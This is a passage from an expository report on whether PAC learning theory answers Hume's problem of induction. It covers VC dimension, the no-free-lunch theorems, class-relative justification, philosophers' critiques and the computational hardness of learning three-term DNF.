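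These assumptions are more specific than the Uniformity Principle, which doesn't specify how the unobserved should resemble the observed. Valiant requires that the frequencies of cases and the rule that labels them stay the same, and that the rule belongs to a learnable class. Both assumptions can also hold in one domain and fail in another, as they may for an island's papayas and its weather.

Aaronson presents PAC learning as an alternative to Bayesian accounts of induction, which require a prior probability for every hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that if a prior expresses someone's actual beliefs, that person should expect no method to do better than the Bayesian one. But two people with different priors may draw different conclusions from the same sample. In PAC learning, the 532 examples that were enough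 to learn a conjunction over 20 variables are enough for both of them, as long as both accept that the target is a conjunction. However, PAC learning does not give them a probability that the particular rule they learned is a good one, as a Bayesian method would.

Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it. Harman and Kulkarni (2011), in *Statistical learning theory as a framework for the philosophy of induction*, offer the theory as a foundation for this account, because the PAC guarantee is a precise claim about how reliable a method is. They also use the theory to correct Karl Popper.

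### Popper's falsifiability and VC dimension

Popper thought science should prefer theories that observations could easily refute, and he equated a theory's simplicity with its falsifiability. He measured this by the largest number d such that no d observations could refute the theory, so a smaller d meant a more falsifiable theory. He claimed d matched the theory's number of adjustable parameters. VC dimension looks similar, because if a class shatters a set of points, no labelling of that set can refute the claim that the target is in the class.

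Popper's number requires every set of d observations to be shattered, whereas VC dimension requires only that some set of that size be shattered. Two labelled points can never refute the class of half-planes. Three can if they lie on one line and the middle one's label differs from the outer two, so Popper's number is 2. Three points in a triangle cannot refute the class whatever their labels, and no set of four points can be shattered, so the VC dimension is 3.

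The gap can be much larger. The family of sine curves sin(ax) has infinite VC dimension, yet four observations can refute it, because no value of a makes sin(ax) positive at 1, 2 and 4 but not at 3. Popper's number for this family is therefore at most 3, and the family has only one parameter, so it is highly falsifiable by either measure.

For someone who wants to learn from a sample, VC dimension is the more useful measure. The unknown distribution might put all its weight on points such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, where the sine curves can fit any labels. A perfect fit there would be no evidence that the chosen curve will get the next point right. Harman and Kulkarni conclude that VC dimension measures a theory's empirical content better than Popper's number or a count of parameters. Sterkenburg notes that they seem reluctant to call it a measure of simplicity, though Popper would have.

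### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved results that appear to undermine any claim that one learning method is better than another. Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law" for generalization. Wolpert credits David Haussler, who also formalized agnostic PAC learning, with naming the results "no free lunch".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose someone has tried five kinds and disliked them all. The three untried kinds could turn out in eight ways, and the table shows how many mistakes three learners make in each case. The first learner predicts N for all three kinds because the tried kinds were all N, the second predicts T for all three, and the third predicts N, T,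 N for no particular reason.

| True labels of the untried kinds | Predicts N N N | Predicts T T T | Predicts N T N |
|---|---|---|---|
| N N N | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| N N T | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N T N | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| T N N | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| N T T | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T N T | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| T T N | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T T T | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every learner averages 1.5 mistakes out of 3, or 50%. Each makes no mistakes in one case, one mistake in three cases, two in another three, and three in the last. Any prediction about an untried kind is right in four of the eight cases and wrong in the other four, so the average is the same whatever the labels of the five kinds already tried, and whether the learner uses induction, counterinduction or any other method.

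This calculation counts errors only on inputs outside the sample, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error. PAC learning counts errors on all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common, a learner that remembers the five labels it has seen gets 1.5 of the 8 wrong on average, or 19%. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result that the two kinds of error differ on average by less than about one in a million when there are 40 yes-or-no features, all inputs are equally likely, and the learner has seen fewer than a million examples. So the disagreement between Wolpert and the learning theorists cannot depend only on how they count errors.

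### The objection to averaging

The 50% figure comes from giving all eight cases equal weight, an assumption critics attacked almost at once. In 1995, R. Bharat Rao and colleagues wrote that learning is impossible by definition in a world where every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely. Similarly, in Laplace's urn, if every sequence of colours is equally likely, rather than every proportion of white balls, the chance that the next ball is white stays at 1/2 however many white balls have been drawn.

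Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the theorems do not assume that the world is like this. He calls the equal weighting a mathematical tool for finding out what can be established about learning algorithms without assumptions. Objecting that the real world is not random doesn't yet give a reason to use one algorithm over another, because there are many ways of not being random, and some of them favour counterinduction. Wolpert also proves a theorem that averages over all prior distributions instead of all labellings. It shows that an algorithm that does better than another on some set of priors does correspondingly worse on the rest.

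Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that an even average over priors is another uniform weighting, one level up, and needs the same defence. They think Wolpert bears the burden of justifying it. They also question whether it makes sense to speak of a probability distribution that generates learning problems for the whole universe. Wolpert is right that non-randomness alone does not single out a learner. But although induction and counterinduction succeed in equally many conceivable cases, they need not be equally likely to succeed in the actual one.

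### A version without averages

A weaker theorem avoids the dispute because its conclusion doesn't involve a distribution over problems. The theorem is that any learner given too few examples fails in some situation where another learner would succeed. The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook applies when the number of examples, m, is at most half the number of possible inputs. The proof starts from the argument used earlier to show that a class of infinite VC dimension is not learnable. Applied to all the labellings of 2m equally likely inputs, that argument shows that the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 for at least one labelling.

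The last step turns this average into a probability. Let p be the probability that the learner's error is at least 1/8. Since the error is never above 1, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. That bound reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

So for this labelling, the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of being wrong on at least an eighth of cases. A learner that ignores the data and always returns this labelling makes no errors. The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, and it doesn't assume that labellings are equally likely.

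With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 1,048,576 inputs, so the theorem covers any learner that sees 524,288 examples or fewer. Yet 532 examples were enough to learn a conjunction with 5% error and 99% confidence. The two results are consistent because they put their quantifiers in a different order:

- **PAC learning:** for every class of finite VC dimension, there are a learner and a sample size that work for every distribution and every target in the class.
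- **No free lunch:** for every learner and every sample size, if there are enough possible inputs, there are a distribution and a target that defeat the learner.

A target on which the conjunction learner fails after 532 examples is not a conjunction. About 3.5 billion of the possible labellings are conjunctions, while the total number of labellings has more than 300,000 digits. The agnostic guarantee covers the other labellings too, but it ensures only a rule nearly as good as the best conjunction, which for most labellings is hardly better than a coin flip. Sterkenburg observes that one can also read the theorem as a proof that the class of all possible rules is not learnable, which agrees with PAC theory.

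### Justification relative to a class

The theorem still seems to leave a sceptical argument unanswered. Every learner fails in some situations, and without assumptions nobody can show that the actual situation isn't one of them, so it appears that nobody can justify using any learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument treats learning algorithms as "data-only", meaning functions of the data alone. Many standard methods are undefined without a second input, such as a hypothesis class for empirical risk minimization or a prior for a Bayesian method. Once someone supplies the class, empirical risk minimization becomes data-only, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the combination. The general method isn't committed to any one class, because the user can supply a different class for a different problem.

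They find a parallel in the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference plausibly needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. Sober argues that Hume looked for a single principle of uniformity, when each inference relies on its own local assumption. In machine learning, the user makes that assumption by choosing the hypothesis class.

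The method can then be justified only relative to the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this "model-relative" justification, where a model is a hypothesis class or a Bayesian prior; this report uses the term "class-relative" justification. They test it by comparing empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the sample, with a learner that picks the rule with the *most*. For a finite class H, the first learner's expected error is at most √(ln|H|/2m) above that of the best rule in H. By the same mathematics, the second learner's expected error is at most the same amount below that of the worst rule in H.

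For conjunctions over 20 variables and 21,817 examples, this margin is about 2.2 percentage points. If the best conjunction is wrong 30% of the time and the worst 70%, empirical risk minimization will have an average error rate of at most 32.2%, and its opposite at least 67.8%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard it as an "aberration" to call these two methods equally justified.

This is compatible with Wolpert's result that both methods average 50% error on unseen inputs when every labelling is equally likely. Suppose that all 1,048,576 inputs are equally common. The sample then covers at most about 2.1% of them, so overall error is within 2.1 points of error on unseen inputs. Empirical risk minimization therefore averages at least 47.9% error overall, and the best conjunction, which is at most 2.2 points better, averages at least 45.7%. By the same reasoning, the worst conjunction averages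 at most 54.3%. The two learners perform about equally because the best and worst conjunctions both average close to 50% error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show more generally that, with a large enough sample, the opposite method can beat empirical risk minimization only when every rule in the class is close to useless.

The same reasoning covers cross-validation, a common way of choosing between learning methods. The simplest form trains each method on half of the data, tests the results on the other half and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert's theorems put this on a par with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one with the most errors. For example, a learner might label each new case by a majority vote of the k most similar training examples. With 10,000 examples, half of them for training, k can be anything from 1 to 5,000. By Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bound, the chosen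 k has an expected error at most 2.9 percentage points above that of the best k. This guarantee is relative to the list of 5,000 candidates, and anti-cross-validation comes equally close to the worst of them.

### An argument for simpler classes

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, and people have often cited learning theory to support it. Sterkenburg thinks the theory does support a version of it, through what he calls a means-ends argument. Someone facing a classification problem already has some beliefs about it and wants a method that works well relative to those beliefs. Only hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension have a learnability guarantee, and the guarantee is stronger when the dimension is lower. So they should express their beliefs as a class of low VC dimension, as far as those beliefs allow.

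For example, a doctor might classify patients using 20 measurements and a half-space rule. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 21. For 5% error and 99% confidence, the general bound for the realizable case requires 26,956 examples. If she has good reason to think that only two of the measurements matter, she can use half-planes, which have a VC dimension of 3, and the bound drops to 3,851.

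In this argument, simplicity is a property of the class, not of any rule in it. A class of a thousand rules needs at most 231 examples in the realizable case for the same error and confidence, however long the rules are. Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978 while studying how the simplicity of hypotheses relates to their credibility. Restricting a language to short descriptions produces a small class, but any other class of the same size would have the same bound. Description length also depends on the language, since someone can always invent a language in which a complicated rule has a short name. VC dimension does not depend on how the rules are described, which is why Sterkenburg prefers it as a measure of simplicity.

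The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that these theorems give no guidance on which class to choose. If a small class happens to contain a rule that fits the data well, the rule will probably go on doing well, but the theory gives no way to know in advance which small class that will be. Sterkenburg accepts this, and his argument depends on the qualification "as far as their beliefs allow". Without it, the best choice would always be a class with a single rule, which has a VC dimension of 0 and leaves nothing to learn.

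When prior beliefs are too weak to pick out one small class, structural risk minimization lets the user make a weaker commitment by ranking a sequence of classes, such as decision trees of increasing depth. The method then balances the number of errors on the sample against the VC dimension of the class. The user still has to choose the sequence. The argument is a reason to state one's assumptions as narrowly as one honestly can, but not a reason to believe that the truth is simple.

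### Justification or conditional statement

A sceptic may object that class-relative justification is only conditional. If the class contains a good rule and the examples are i.i.d., then the method will probably find a good rule. Hume could accept this, because it is a priori reasoning, and he never denied that one can deduce conclusions about the future from premises about the future. The guarantee is also available for any class, however implausible its rules. Suppose an astrologer predicts which patients will recover from an illness, using rules that each list the star signs of those who will. There are 2¹² = 4,096 such rules, and 10,893 patients are enough for the astrologer to find, with 99% confidence, a rule whose accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the best one's. A doctor with 4,096 rules based on blood tests gets the same guarantee from the same number of patients.

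The sceptic's description is accurate for conclusions about how often the chosen rule will be right, but less fair to the choice of method. The agnostic guarantee doesn't depend on whether the class contains a good rule. So, given i.i.d. examples, the astrologer has a reason to use empirical risk minimization rather than its opposite, and would still have it after discovering that astrology is worthless.

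The astrologer can also make that discovery. By uniform convergence, with 99% probability, the observed error rate of each of the 4,096 rules on a sample of 10,893 patients will be within 2.5 percentage points of its true rate. If star signs are irrelevant and half of all patients recover, no rule will then have an observed error below 47.5%. If the doctor's class contains a good rule, she will see a much lower figure. So users can check the premise that the class contains a good rule, although the check relies on the same assumption about sampling as the guarantee.

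Wolpert identifies a limit to such checks. Averaged over all priors, the expected error on unseen inputs is the same whatever error rate the learner observed on the sample. Uniform convergence still holds, because it concerns how often the observed error is far from the true error, and if labels are random, a class fixed in advance will very rarely fit a large sample well. But someone who has observed a low error may want to know whether it is one of those rare flukes. Answering that requires an assumption about how common learnable patterns are compared with random ones, and the PAC guarantee does not supply one.

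Sterkenburg argues that those who demand more misunderstand what justification is for. He draws on a tradition in the philosophy of science that includes Charles Peirce, Isaac Levi and Bas van Fraassen. On this view, inquirers always start with beliefs they do not actually doubt, and merely writing down a question about one of them does not create a doubt that needs answering. The interesting problem is how to improve those beliefs when new data arrive, which can be done well or badly. A guarantee relative to a class is the right sort of guarantee for that task. The defence offers little to persuade someone who rejects this picture of inquiry and wants to know whether the starting beliefs are themselves reasonable.

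The philosopher Gerhard Schurz makes a stronger claim for a similar kind of guarantee. A forecaster who watches a fixed pool of other forecasters and weights their predictions by past success will do nearly as well as the best of them in the long run. This holds for every possible sequence of events, with no assumption about probabilities, and Schurz concludes that it solves Hume's problem. Wolpert accepts the mathematics and counts the result as a "free lunch". His own theorems compare the average performance of each algorithm separately, so they do not rule out guarantees about how two algorithms compare on the same sequence. But he denies that the result justifies induction as scientists practise it, because scientists usually consider only a few theories and rarely revise their choice, and the guarantee is weak under those conditions. The guarantee also has the same gap as the PAC guarantee,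 since a forecaster can match the best of the pool and still predict badly if every forecaster in the pool does.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald claim less than Schurz does. They accept that fully justifying a learner's conclusions would require justifying the hypothesis class and the assumptions built into the learning problem. Those justifications would probably rest on earlier inductions with assumptions of their own, and so on with no obvious end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that this regress soon goes outside machine learning, because people rarely arrive at their hypothesis classes by running a learning algorithm. They therefore think that the no-free-lunch theorems do not deepen Hume's scepticism, and that the question of what ultimately justifies a learner's conclusions is the original problem of induction.

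## The view that PAC learning leaves Hume's problem where it was

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that learning theory does not justify the hypothesis class or the assumptions built into a learning problem. Critics think this leaves most of Hume's question unanswered. They accept the theorems but either object to the premises or doubt that the conclusion is much use to someone who has to rely on one particular rule.

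### The same source for past and future

In 1703, 36 years before Hume first published on induction, the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli described his law of large numbers in a letter to Leibniz. If he compared many pairs of one young and one old person, and the young person outlived the old one in 1,000 pairs and died first in 500, he would conclude that a young person is twice as likely to outlive an old one as to die first. Leibniz replied that new diseases attack mankind, so observing any number of deaths does not "set limits on the nature of things".

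Glenn Shafer, who works on the foundations of probability, retells this exchange in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium on Harman and Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning*. He considers the i.i.d. assumption very special and doubts that it is reasonable in many applications. Hoeffding's inequality quantifies Bernoulli's argument: with 1,500 pairs, there is at least a 95% chance that the observed share is within 3.5 percentage points of the true one. But a plague that mainly kills the young would change the true share, and observing more pairs before the plague would not help estimate the new one.

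PAC learning assumes that the sample and the later cases come from the same distribution. This assumption is a more specific version of the Uniformity Principle, so Hume's dilemma applies to it too. Arguing that the distribution will stay fixed because it has stayed fixed so far would be circular.

The best reply is that learning is possible under a weaker assumption than the textbook one. Exchangeability, which requires only that reordering the examples would not change their probability, is slightly weaker. Assuming it instead doesn't help much, because according to Shafer, the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability. Researchers therefore shuffle the examples first. Shuffling makes the training examples resemble the test examples, but it can't do the same for future cases, which aren't yet available to shuffle.

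A more useful relaxation lets the distribution of inputs change. Shafer points out that many methods predict well as long as the chance of each label, given the features, stays the same. If an island starts growing more orange papayas, a rule that links colour to taste may work as well as before. But this assumes that the link is stable, and in Leibniz's example the disease breaks the link between age and survival.

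Shafer and two colleagues have also found a method, which they call defensive forecasting, that assumes no background distribution. A forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and learns what happened before making the next forecast. The forecaster can choose the probabilities so that they pass statistical tests against the record, whatever the weather does. This avoids Leibniz's objection, but the guarantee covers only how well a long run of forecasts matches the outcomes. It doesn't give a reason to expect rain tomorrow, and it doesn't apply to someone who has to judge a single case without feedback.

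### The data cannot choose the class

Goodman's "grue" shows why no amount of data could settle which hypothesis class to use. A learner can learn the conjunctions over 20 variables from 532 examples. For any future date *t*, each conjunction has a twin that agrees with it until *t* and gives the opposite answer afterwards. There are as many twins as conjunctions, so the same bound of 532 examples applies to the class of twins. The two classes also have the same VC dimension, because reversing the labels at a fixed set of points does not change which sets a class can shatter.

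Each twin makes the same errors as its conjunction on any data collected before *t*. If empirical risk minimization picks a conjunction from the original class, it can therefore pick that conjunction's twin from the other class. The two rules disagree about every case after *t*. Preferring classes of low VC dimension doesn't help, since the two classes have the same VC dimension.

Both learners have the same PAC guarantee without contradiction, because the guarantee covers only cases from the distribution that supplied the sample. If that distribution regularly produced cases from after *t*, a large enough sample would contain some of them, and they would show which class is wrong. If it produced none, neither learner's guarantee covers cases from after *t*.

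Adding that things go on after *t* as they did before is not enough, because the i.i.d. assumption has to be stated in some vocabulary and the theory does not specify one. If all emeralds go on being green, the share of new emeralds that are grue falls from 100% to zero at *t*. If they go on being grue, the share that are green falls to zero. Assuming a fixed distribution over green and non-green emeralds is therefore different from assuming a fixed distribution over grue and non-grue ones.

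Formal learning theory, a non-statistical tradition that goes back to Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, offers a partial reply. Its standard is learning in the limit, which requires a method to eventually settle permanently on the correct hypothesis, whatever observations arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) applies this standard to grue. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or all are grue for some switching date. One rule conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, and then adopts the grue hypothesis with that date. This rule settles on the truth in every case. A second rule, which always conjectures that the switch is about to happen, never settles on the truth if all emeralds are green.

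This argument works equally well in the green or grue vocabulary, but it depends on the list of possibilities. According to the entry, for some other lists the same analysis recommends projecting grue from a sample of green emeralds. So the user still has to assume which sequences of observations are possible.

Defenders of class-relative justification can answer that no known theory of induction extracts the right vocabulary from the data, and that PAC learning at least requires users to state the class they are relying on. This is a good defence of PAC learning against its rivals, but those who give it concede that Goodman's question remains open.

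### What the 99% refers to

Suppose a hidden rule marks each face of a fair die as winning or losing. A player tries to learn the rule by rolling the die while a dealer announces whether each roll wins. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. For ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound is (ln 64 + ln 100)/0.16, which rounds up to 55 rolls. Getting one face wrong gives an error of about 17%, so a rule with an error of at most 16% must be correct on every face. After 55 rolls, the player therefore has at least a 99% chance of learning the rule exactly.

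Now suppose the player rolls 55 times and never gets a six. This happens about once in 23,000 attempts, and she knows it has happened to her. She has seen how the other five faces are marked but has no information about the six, so she guesses its marking by tossing a coin. The guarantee still holds, because it describes attempts in general. But she should not be 99% confident in her rule, since it is equally likely to be right or wrong. A player who has seen all six faces can be certain that her rule is perfect.

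The philosopher Michael Strevens, writing in Abstracta, thinks this kind of gap makes learning theory a strange basis for relying on science. He describes a view, drawn mainly from the formal learning theorists Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour, on which methods are justified, rather than the beliefs they produce. Someone boarding an aircraft would like to hear that there is good reason to believe the aerodynamic theory behind its design, but on this view the most anyone can offer is that the theory came from a method that will eventually reach the truth. Strevens says he can't tell whether Harman and Kulkarni hold this view.

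PAC learning can give the traveller a better guarantee than "eventually", which is that a method, given a specified amount of data, produces a bad rule at most 1% of the time. Someone who relies on 1,000 such rules should expect no more than about ten bad ones, and that is a good reason to use the method. When a person knows nothing special about the sample, 99% seems the natural degree of confidence that the rule it produced is good.

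But the theorem does not provide the further principle needed to move from the method's success rate to confidence in one rule. It is also unclear which success rate to use. The unlucky player's rule came from the method "roll 55 times", which succeeds at least 99% of the time, but also from the method "roll 55 times, see no six and toss a coin", which succeeds half the time. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It matters for Harman and Kulkarni, who want to connect the PAC guarantee to the view that beliefs are justified when a reliable method produces them. Shafer raises it for jurors, who hear opposing lawyers assign the same case to different groups, and he thinks machine learning offers no guidance on how to choose.

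This objection is the hardest to dismiss as a demand for the impossible, because the unlucky player accepts every assumption of the theory and still cannot use its 99% figure. She isn't asking for a proof that dice will keep behaving as they have.

### Accurate rules that are false or explain nothing

A rule can predict well without being true. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have influenza. The yes-or-no rule with the fewest errors is "all of them have it", which is wrong about 30% of them. The truth is that 70% have it, but the learner isn't designed to find that figure. Strevens argues more generally that, unless the world is deterministic, the best rule in statistical learning theory is a useful approximation that one can be fairly sure is false, however much data supports it.

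He then imagines a science built entirely on such nearest-neighbour rules. One could predict the fitness of a new variant of a bacterium by averaging the fitness of the known variants most like it, which is a sensible shortcut when nobody has a better theory. But a science made up only of such rules would have no laws or causal models, just an enormous and growing bank of data.

Paul Thagard, another contributor to the Abstracta symposium, argues that the goals of inductive inference include understanding as well as reliability. Scientists inferred the existence of electrons, genes and viruses because these explained what they observed. The same kind of inference also led scientists to believe in phlogiston, caloric and the luminiferous ether, none of which exist, so it is often unreliable. Thagard thinks the successes are worth the failures. He adds that reliable conclusions can be pointless.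 For example, he could spend an afternoon confirming that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms.

VC dimension does not appear to track explanatory value either. Newton's theory of gravitation can accommodate irregular orbits if astronomers posit unseen bodies. This worked for Uranus, whose orbit led to the discovery of Neptune, but failed for Mercury, where astronomers posited a planet, Vulcan, that doesn't exist. Strevens suggests that this flexibility would give the theory a high capacity to fit data, although many philosophers treat the theory as a model of simple, unifying explanation. He is tentative, because it isn't clear which family of rules the theory belongs to.

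These are good reasons not to treat PAC learning as a complete theory of scientific inference. They count less against the claim that it answers Hume, whose example was a prediction about bread. A reason to think a rule will be right about 95 of the next 100 loaves would be a substantial answer to him, even if nobody knew why bread nourishes. Thagard also accepts that learning theory is useful for judging how reliable a method is.

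### Recognizing a learnable class

Harman and Kulkarni present finite VC dimension as the condition under which choosing the rule that best fits the data is reliable. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, asks whether anyone can tell when that condition holds. This is a weaker problem than Hume's, because it assumes that some inductive methods work and concerns whether people can pick them out.

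The argument uses a connection with mathematical logic that Michael Laskowski established in 1992. A formula with two variables, *x* and *y*, defines a class of rules, one for each value of *y*. For example, "*x* is greater than *y*" defines all the rules that answer yes above some threshold. Logicians had independently identified a property of formulas, called NIP, that holds exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. Over the real numbers, every formula built from addition and multiplication has this property, and this remains true if exponentiation is also allowed. If the sine function is allowed, some formulas lack the property, which fits the infinite VC dimension of the sine curves.

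Zhao proves that no algorithm can take an arbitrary formula about whole numbers, built from addition and multiplication, and determine whether its class has finite VC dimension. In simplified form, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any computer program and list the inputs on which it eventually halts, numbering them from 0.
2. Construct a formula whose class has one rule for each input on the list. Rule number *k* answers yes to the number *x* if digit *x* of *k*, written in binary and counted from the right starting at 0, is 1.
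3. If the list has eight entries, rules 0 to 7 produce all eight labellings of the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Eight rules cannot shatter a larger set, so the VC dimension is 3.
4. If the list never ends, the class shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

An algorithm that recognized finite VC dimension could therefore determine whether any given program halts on only finitely many inputs, and no algorithm can do that. Recognizing finite VC dimension is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm could do it even if allowed to change its answer any finite number of times before settling, so learning in the limit is impossible here too.

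This proves that no single procedure works for every formula, but people may still be able to judge the classes they actually use. Similarly, Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but programmers still know that many particular programs do. Zhao accepts that once someone has fixed a class, they can usually tell whether its VC dimension is finite. The complaint is that this only moves the problem. Just as the method is reliable in some situations and not in others, the condition for its reliability holds in some and not in others, and there is no general way to tell which.

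That complaint has some force when applied to i.i.d. sampling, but little when applied to VC dimension. The person who uses PAC learning chooses the class, and can choose conjunctions, rectangles or half-spaces, whose VC dimension has already been proved finite. If a computer stores each rule in a fixed number of bits, the class is also finite, and so is its VC dimension. In such cases, it is still uncertain whether the dimension is small enough for the available data. Zhao replies that knowing the dimension is finite may not help much, since people often cannot calculate it.

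### Steel and Howson on learning in the limit

The most direct claim that learning theory answers Hume concerns formal learning theory, not PAC learning. Steel (2010), in *What If the Principle of Induction Is Normative*, calls a method logically reliable if it is certain to eventually settle on the truth for every sequence of data that is possible given what we know. He treats the principle of induction as a rule for investigators. Kaiser (2018), in *Sur le problème de l'induction*, states the rule as accepting a generalization after at least *n* positive instances and no counterexample, and rejecting it if a counterexample appears.

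Someone who follows the rule will eventually be right about whether all ravens are black. If a white raven ever appears, they reject the generalization. If none does, they accept it after *n* ravens and never have to change their minds. By contrast, a sceptic who suspends judgement until a counterexample appears will never reach the right answer if all ravens are black, and someone who ignores a white raven will go on being wrong. Following the rule is therefore necessary and sufficient for logical reliability on this question.

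Steel thinks this exposes a gap in Hume's dilemma. Hume assumed that the principle had to be either a relation of ideas or a matter of fact, but it could instead be a norm, supported by a proof that following it serves a goal. In Steel's example, arithmetic alone shows that the way to divide $611 equally among 13 people is to give each person $47. Since the argument for induction also relies only on proof, he concludes that it isn't circular.

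The philosopher Colin Howson (2011) argues in *No answer to Hume* that Steel's attempt to answer Hume is fallacious and that formal learning theory cannot answer him even in principle. In Kaiser's account, Howson removes "all emeralds are green" from the set of hypotheses and leaves "all emeralds are grue". If emeralds are green, an investigator can then follow the principle of induction and never reach the truth. Howson thinks that assuming the set contains the truth begs the question.

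Steel answered that his claim covered only simple cases, where the set contains one generalization and its negation. He argued that removing a hypothesis changes the problem, because the set is part of it. He added that an investigator who suspects that the truth is missing needs a method for adding hypotheses, which must also follow the principle. Kaiser thinks this avoids Howson's objection rather than answering it. He instead requires the set to consist of a generalization and its negation, since logic then guarantees that one of them is true.

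Kaiser's repair works, but a bigger weakness remains. The principle does not specify *n*, or what to believe before reaching it. One person might accept that all ravens are black after seeing ten, while another insists until the trillionth that the next raven will be white. Both are logically reliable in Steel's sense. Steel's argument gives people who want to answer the question a reason to generalize at some point, but not a way to know whether they have seen enough ravens, whereas Hume's question was about the next loaf of bread. On this limitation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the right answer.

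The PAC guarantee does come with a number of examples. The table compares the two.

| | Learning in the limit | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Every sequence the background assumptions allow | Independent draws from one fixed distribution |
| Sample size | No limit known in advance | Fixed in advance |
| Result | The correct hypothesis | A rule with error at most ε, or within ε of the best in the class |
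| Permitted failures | None | At most a fraction δ of samples |
| When it is possible | Each hypothesis is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or", possibly infinite | The class has finite VC dimension |

Some surprising things become learnable if the sample size doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Every finite set of observations is compatible with both hypotheses, so no fixed number of swans could show which is true. But an investigator can start with either hypothesis and switch whenever more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, and from some point on the investigator will be right.

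Steel's guarantee avoids the objection to i.i.d. sampling, but we can't use it to tell when to trust the result. The PAC guarantee gives a sample size because it assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, which Leibniz and Hume would both question.

### Where the two sides disagree

The critics and the defenders agree more than their conclusions suggest. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, argues that Hume was right: observations support a conclusion only in combination with at least one further assumption, one that gives more weight to some of the possibilities compatible with the evidence than to others. He thinks inductive reasoning can be sound given such an assumption, but that logic does not justify the assumption. Howson has Bayesian priors in mind, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald also include hypothesis classes. His view is otherwise close to their class-relative justification,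 but he takes it to vindicate Hume, while they take it to show what a learning method can be justified in doing.

Much of the dispute over i.i.d. sampling and the choice of class is therefore about which question to ask. In the Abstracta symposium, Harman and Kulkarni describe their work as one sort of response to the traditional problem, which they take to be "what can be shown a priori about induction". The PAC theorems show a good deal about that, but Hume asked a different question, namely what supports the expectation that the next loaf will nourish.

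They disagree more directly about whether a good method justifies the beliefs it produces. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable method produced it, a PAC guarantee can justify beliefs, as long as its assumptions hold. The die game is a reason to doubt this, or at least to ask for a rule that identifies the relevant method. Zhao also disagrees directly with Harman and Kulkarni, accepting their question but arguing that their answer is incomplete.

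The other real disagreement is whether it is a defect to rely on assumptions one cannot justify. Sterkenburg thinks inquirers need not defend beliefs that nobody actually doubts. Howson thinks the lack of a justification is an important discovery, though he does not conclude that relying on science is misguided. Given the same data and starting assumptions, neither has an argument for telling a scientist to stop generalizing.

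## How well the PAC criterion has served in practice

The dispute over Hume does not settle whether the PAC criterion was worth adopting. Theorists wanted it to find out what machines can learn from examples, and it has worked well for that. It led them to results about computing time that a theory of sample size alone would have missed, and to a learning method still in wide use. It has done much worse at explaining why large neural networks work.

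### Enough data but not enough time

Valiant's definition limits both the number of examples and the running time, and a class can meet one limit but not the other. An example is the class of three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which join three conjunctions with "or", as in "tasty if it is orange and soft, or yellow and heavy, or small and fragrant". There are at most 3⁶⁰ such formulas over 20 variables, so for 5% error and 99% confidence the finite-class bound is 1,411 examples, less than three times the 532 for a single conjunction.

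The hard part is finding a formula that fits the examples. In 1988, Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved this by turning a well-known hard problem into a learning problem. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. The problem is to give each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one whenever one exists. For three terms, the translation works like this:

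1. Create one variable for each point in the graph.
2. For each point, write a positive example in which that point's variable is false and all the others are true.
3. For each line, write a negative example in which the variables of its two endpoints are false and all the others are true.
4. Given a valid colouring, build one term for each colour. The term requires every variable to be true except those of the points with that colour. The resulting formula fits all the examples.
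5. Conversely, anyone who has a three-term formula that fits all the examples can read a valid colouring off it.

Suppose points 1, 2 and 3 are all joined to one another and point 4 is joined only to point 3. Points 1 and 4 are red, 2 is blue and 3 is green. The red term is "x₂ and x₃", and the positive example for point 1, (0, 1, 1, 1), satisfies it. The negative example for the line between 3 and 4, (1, 1, 0, 0), fails the red term because x₃ is false, and fails the blue and green terms because both require x₄.

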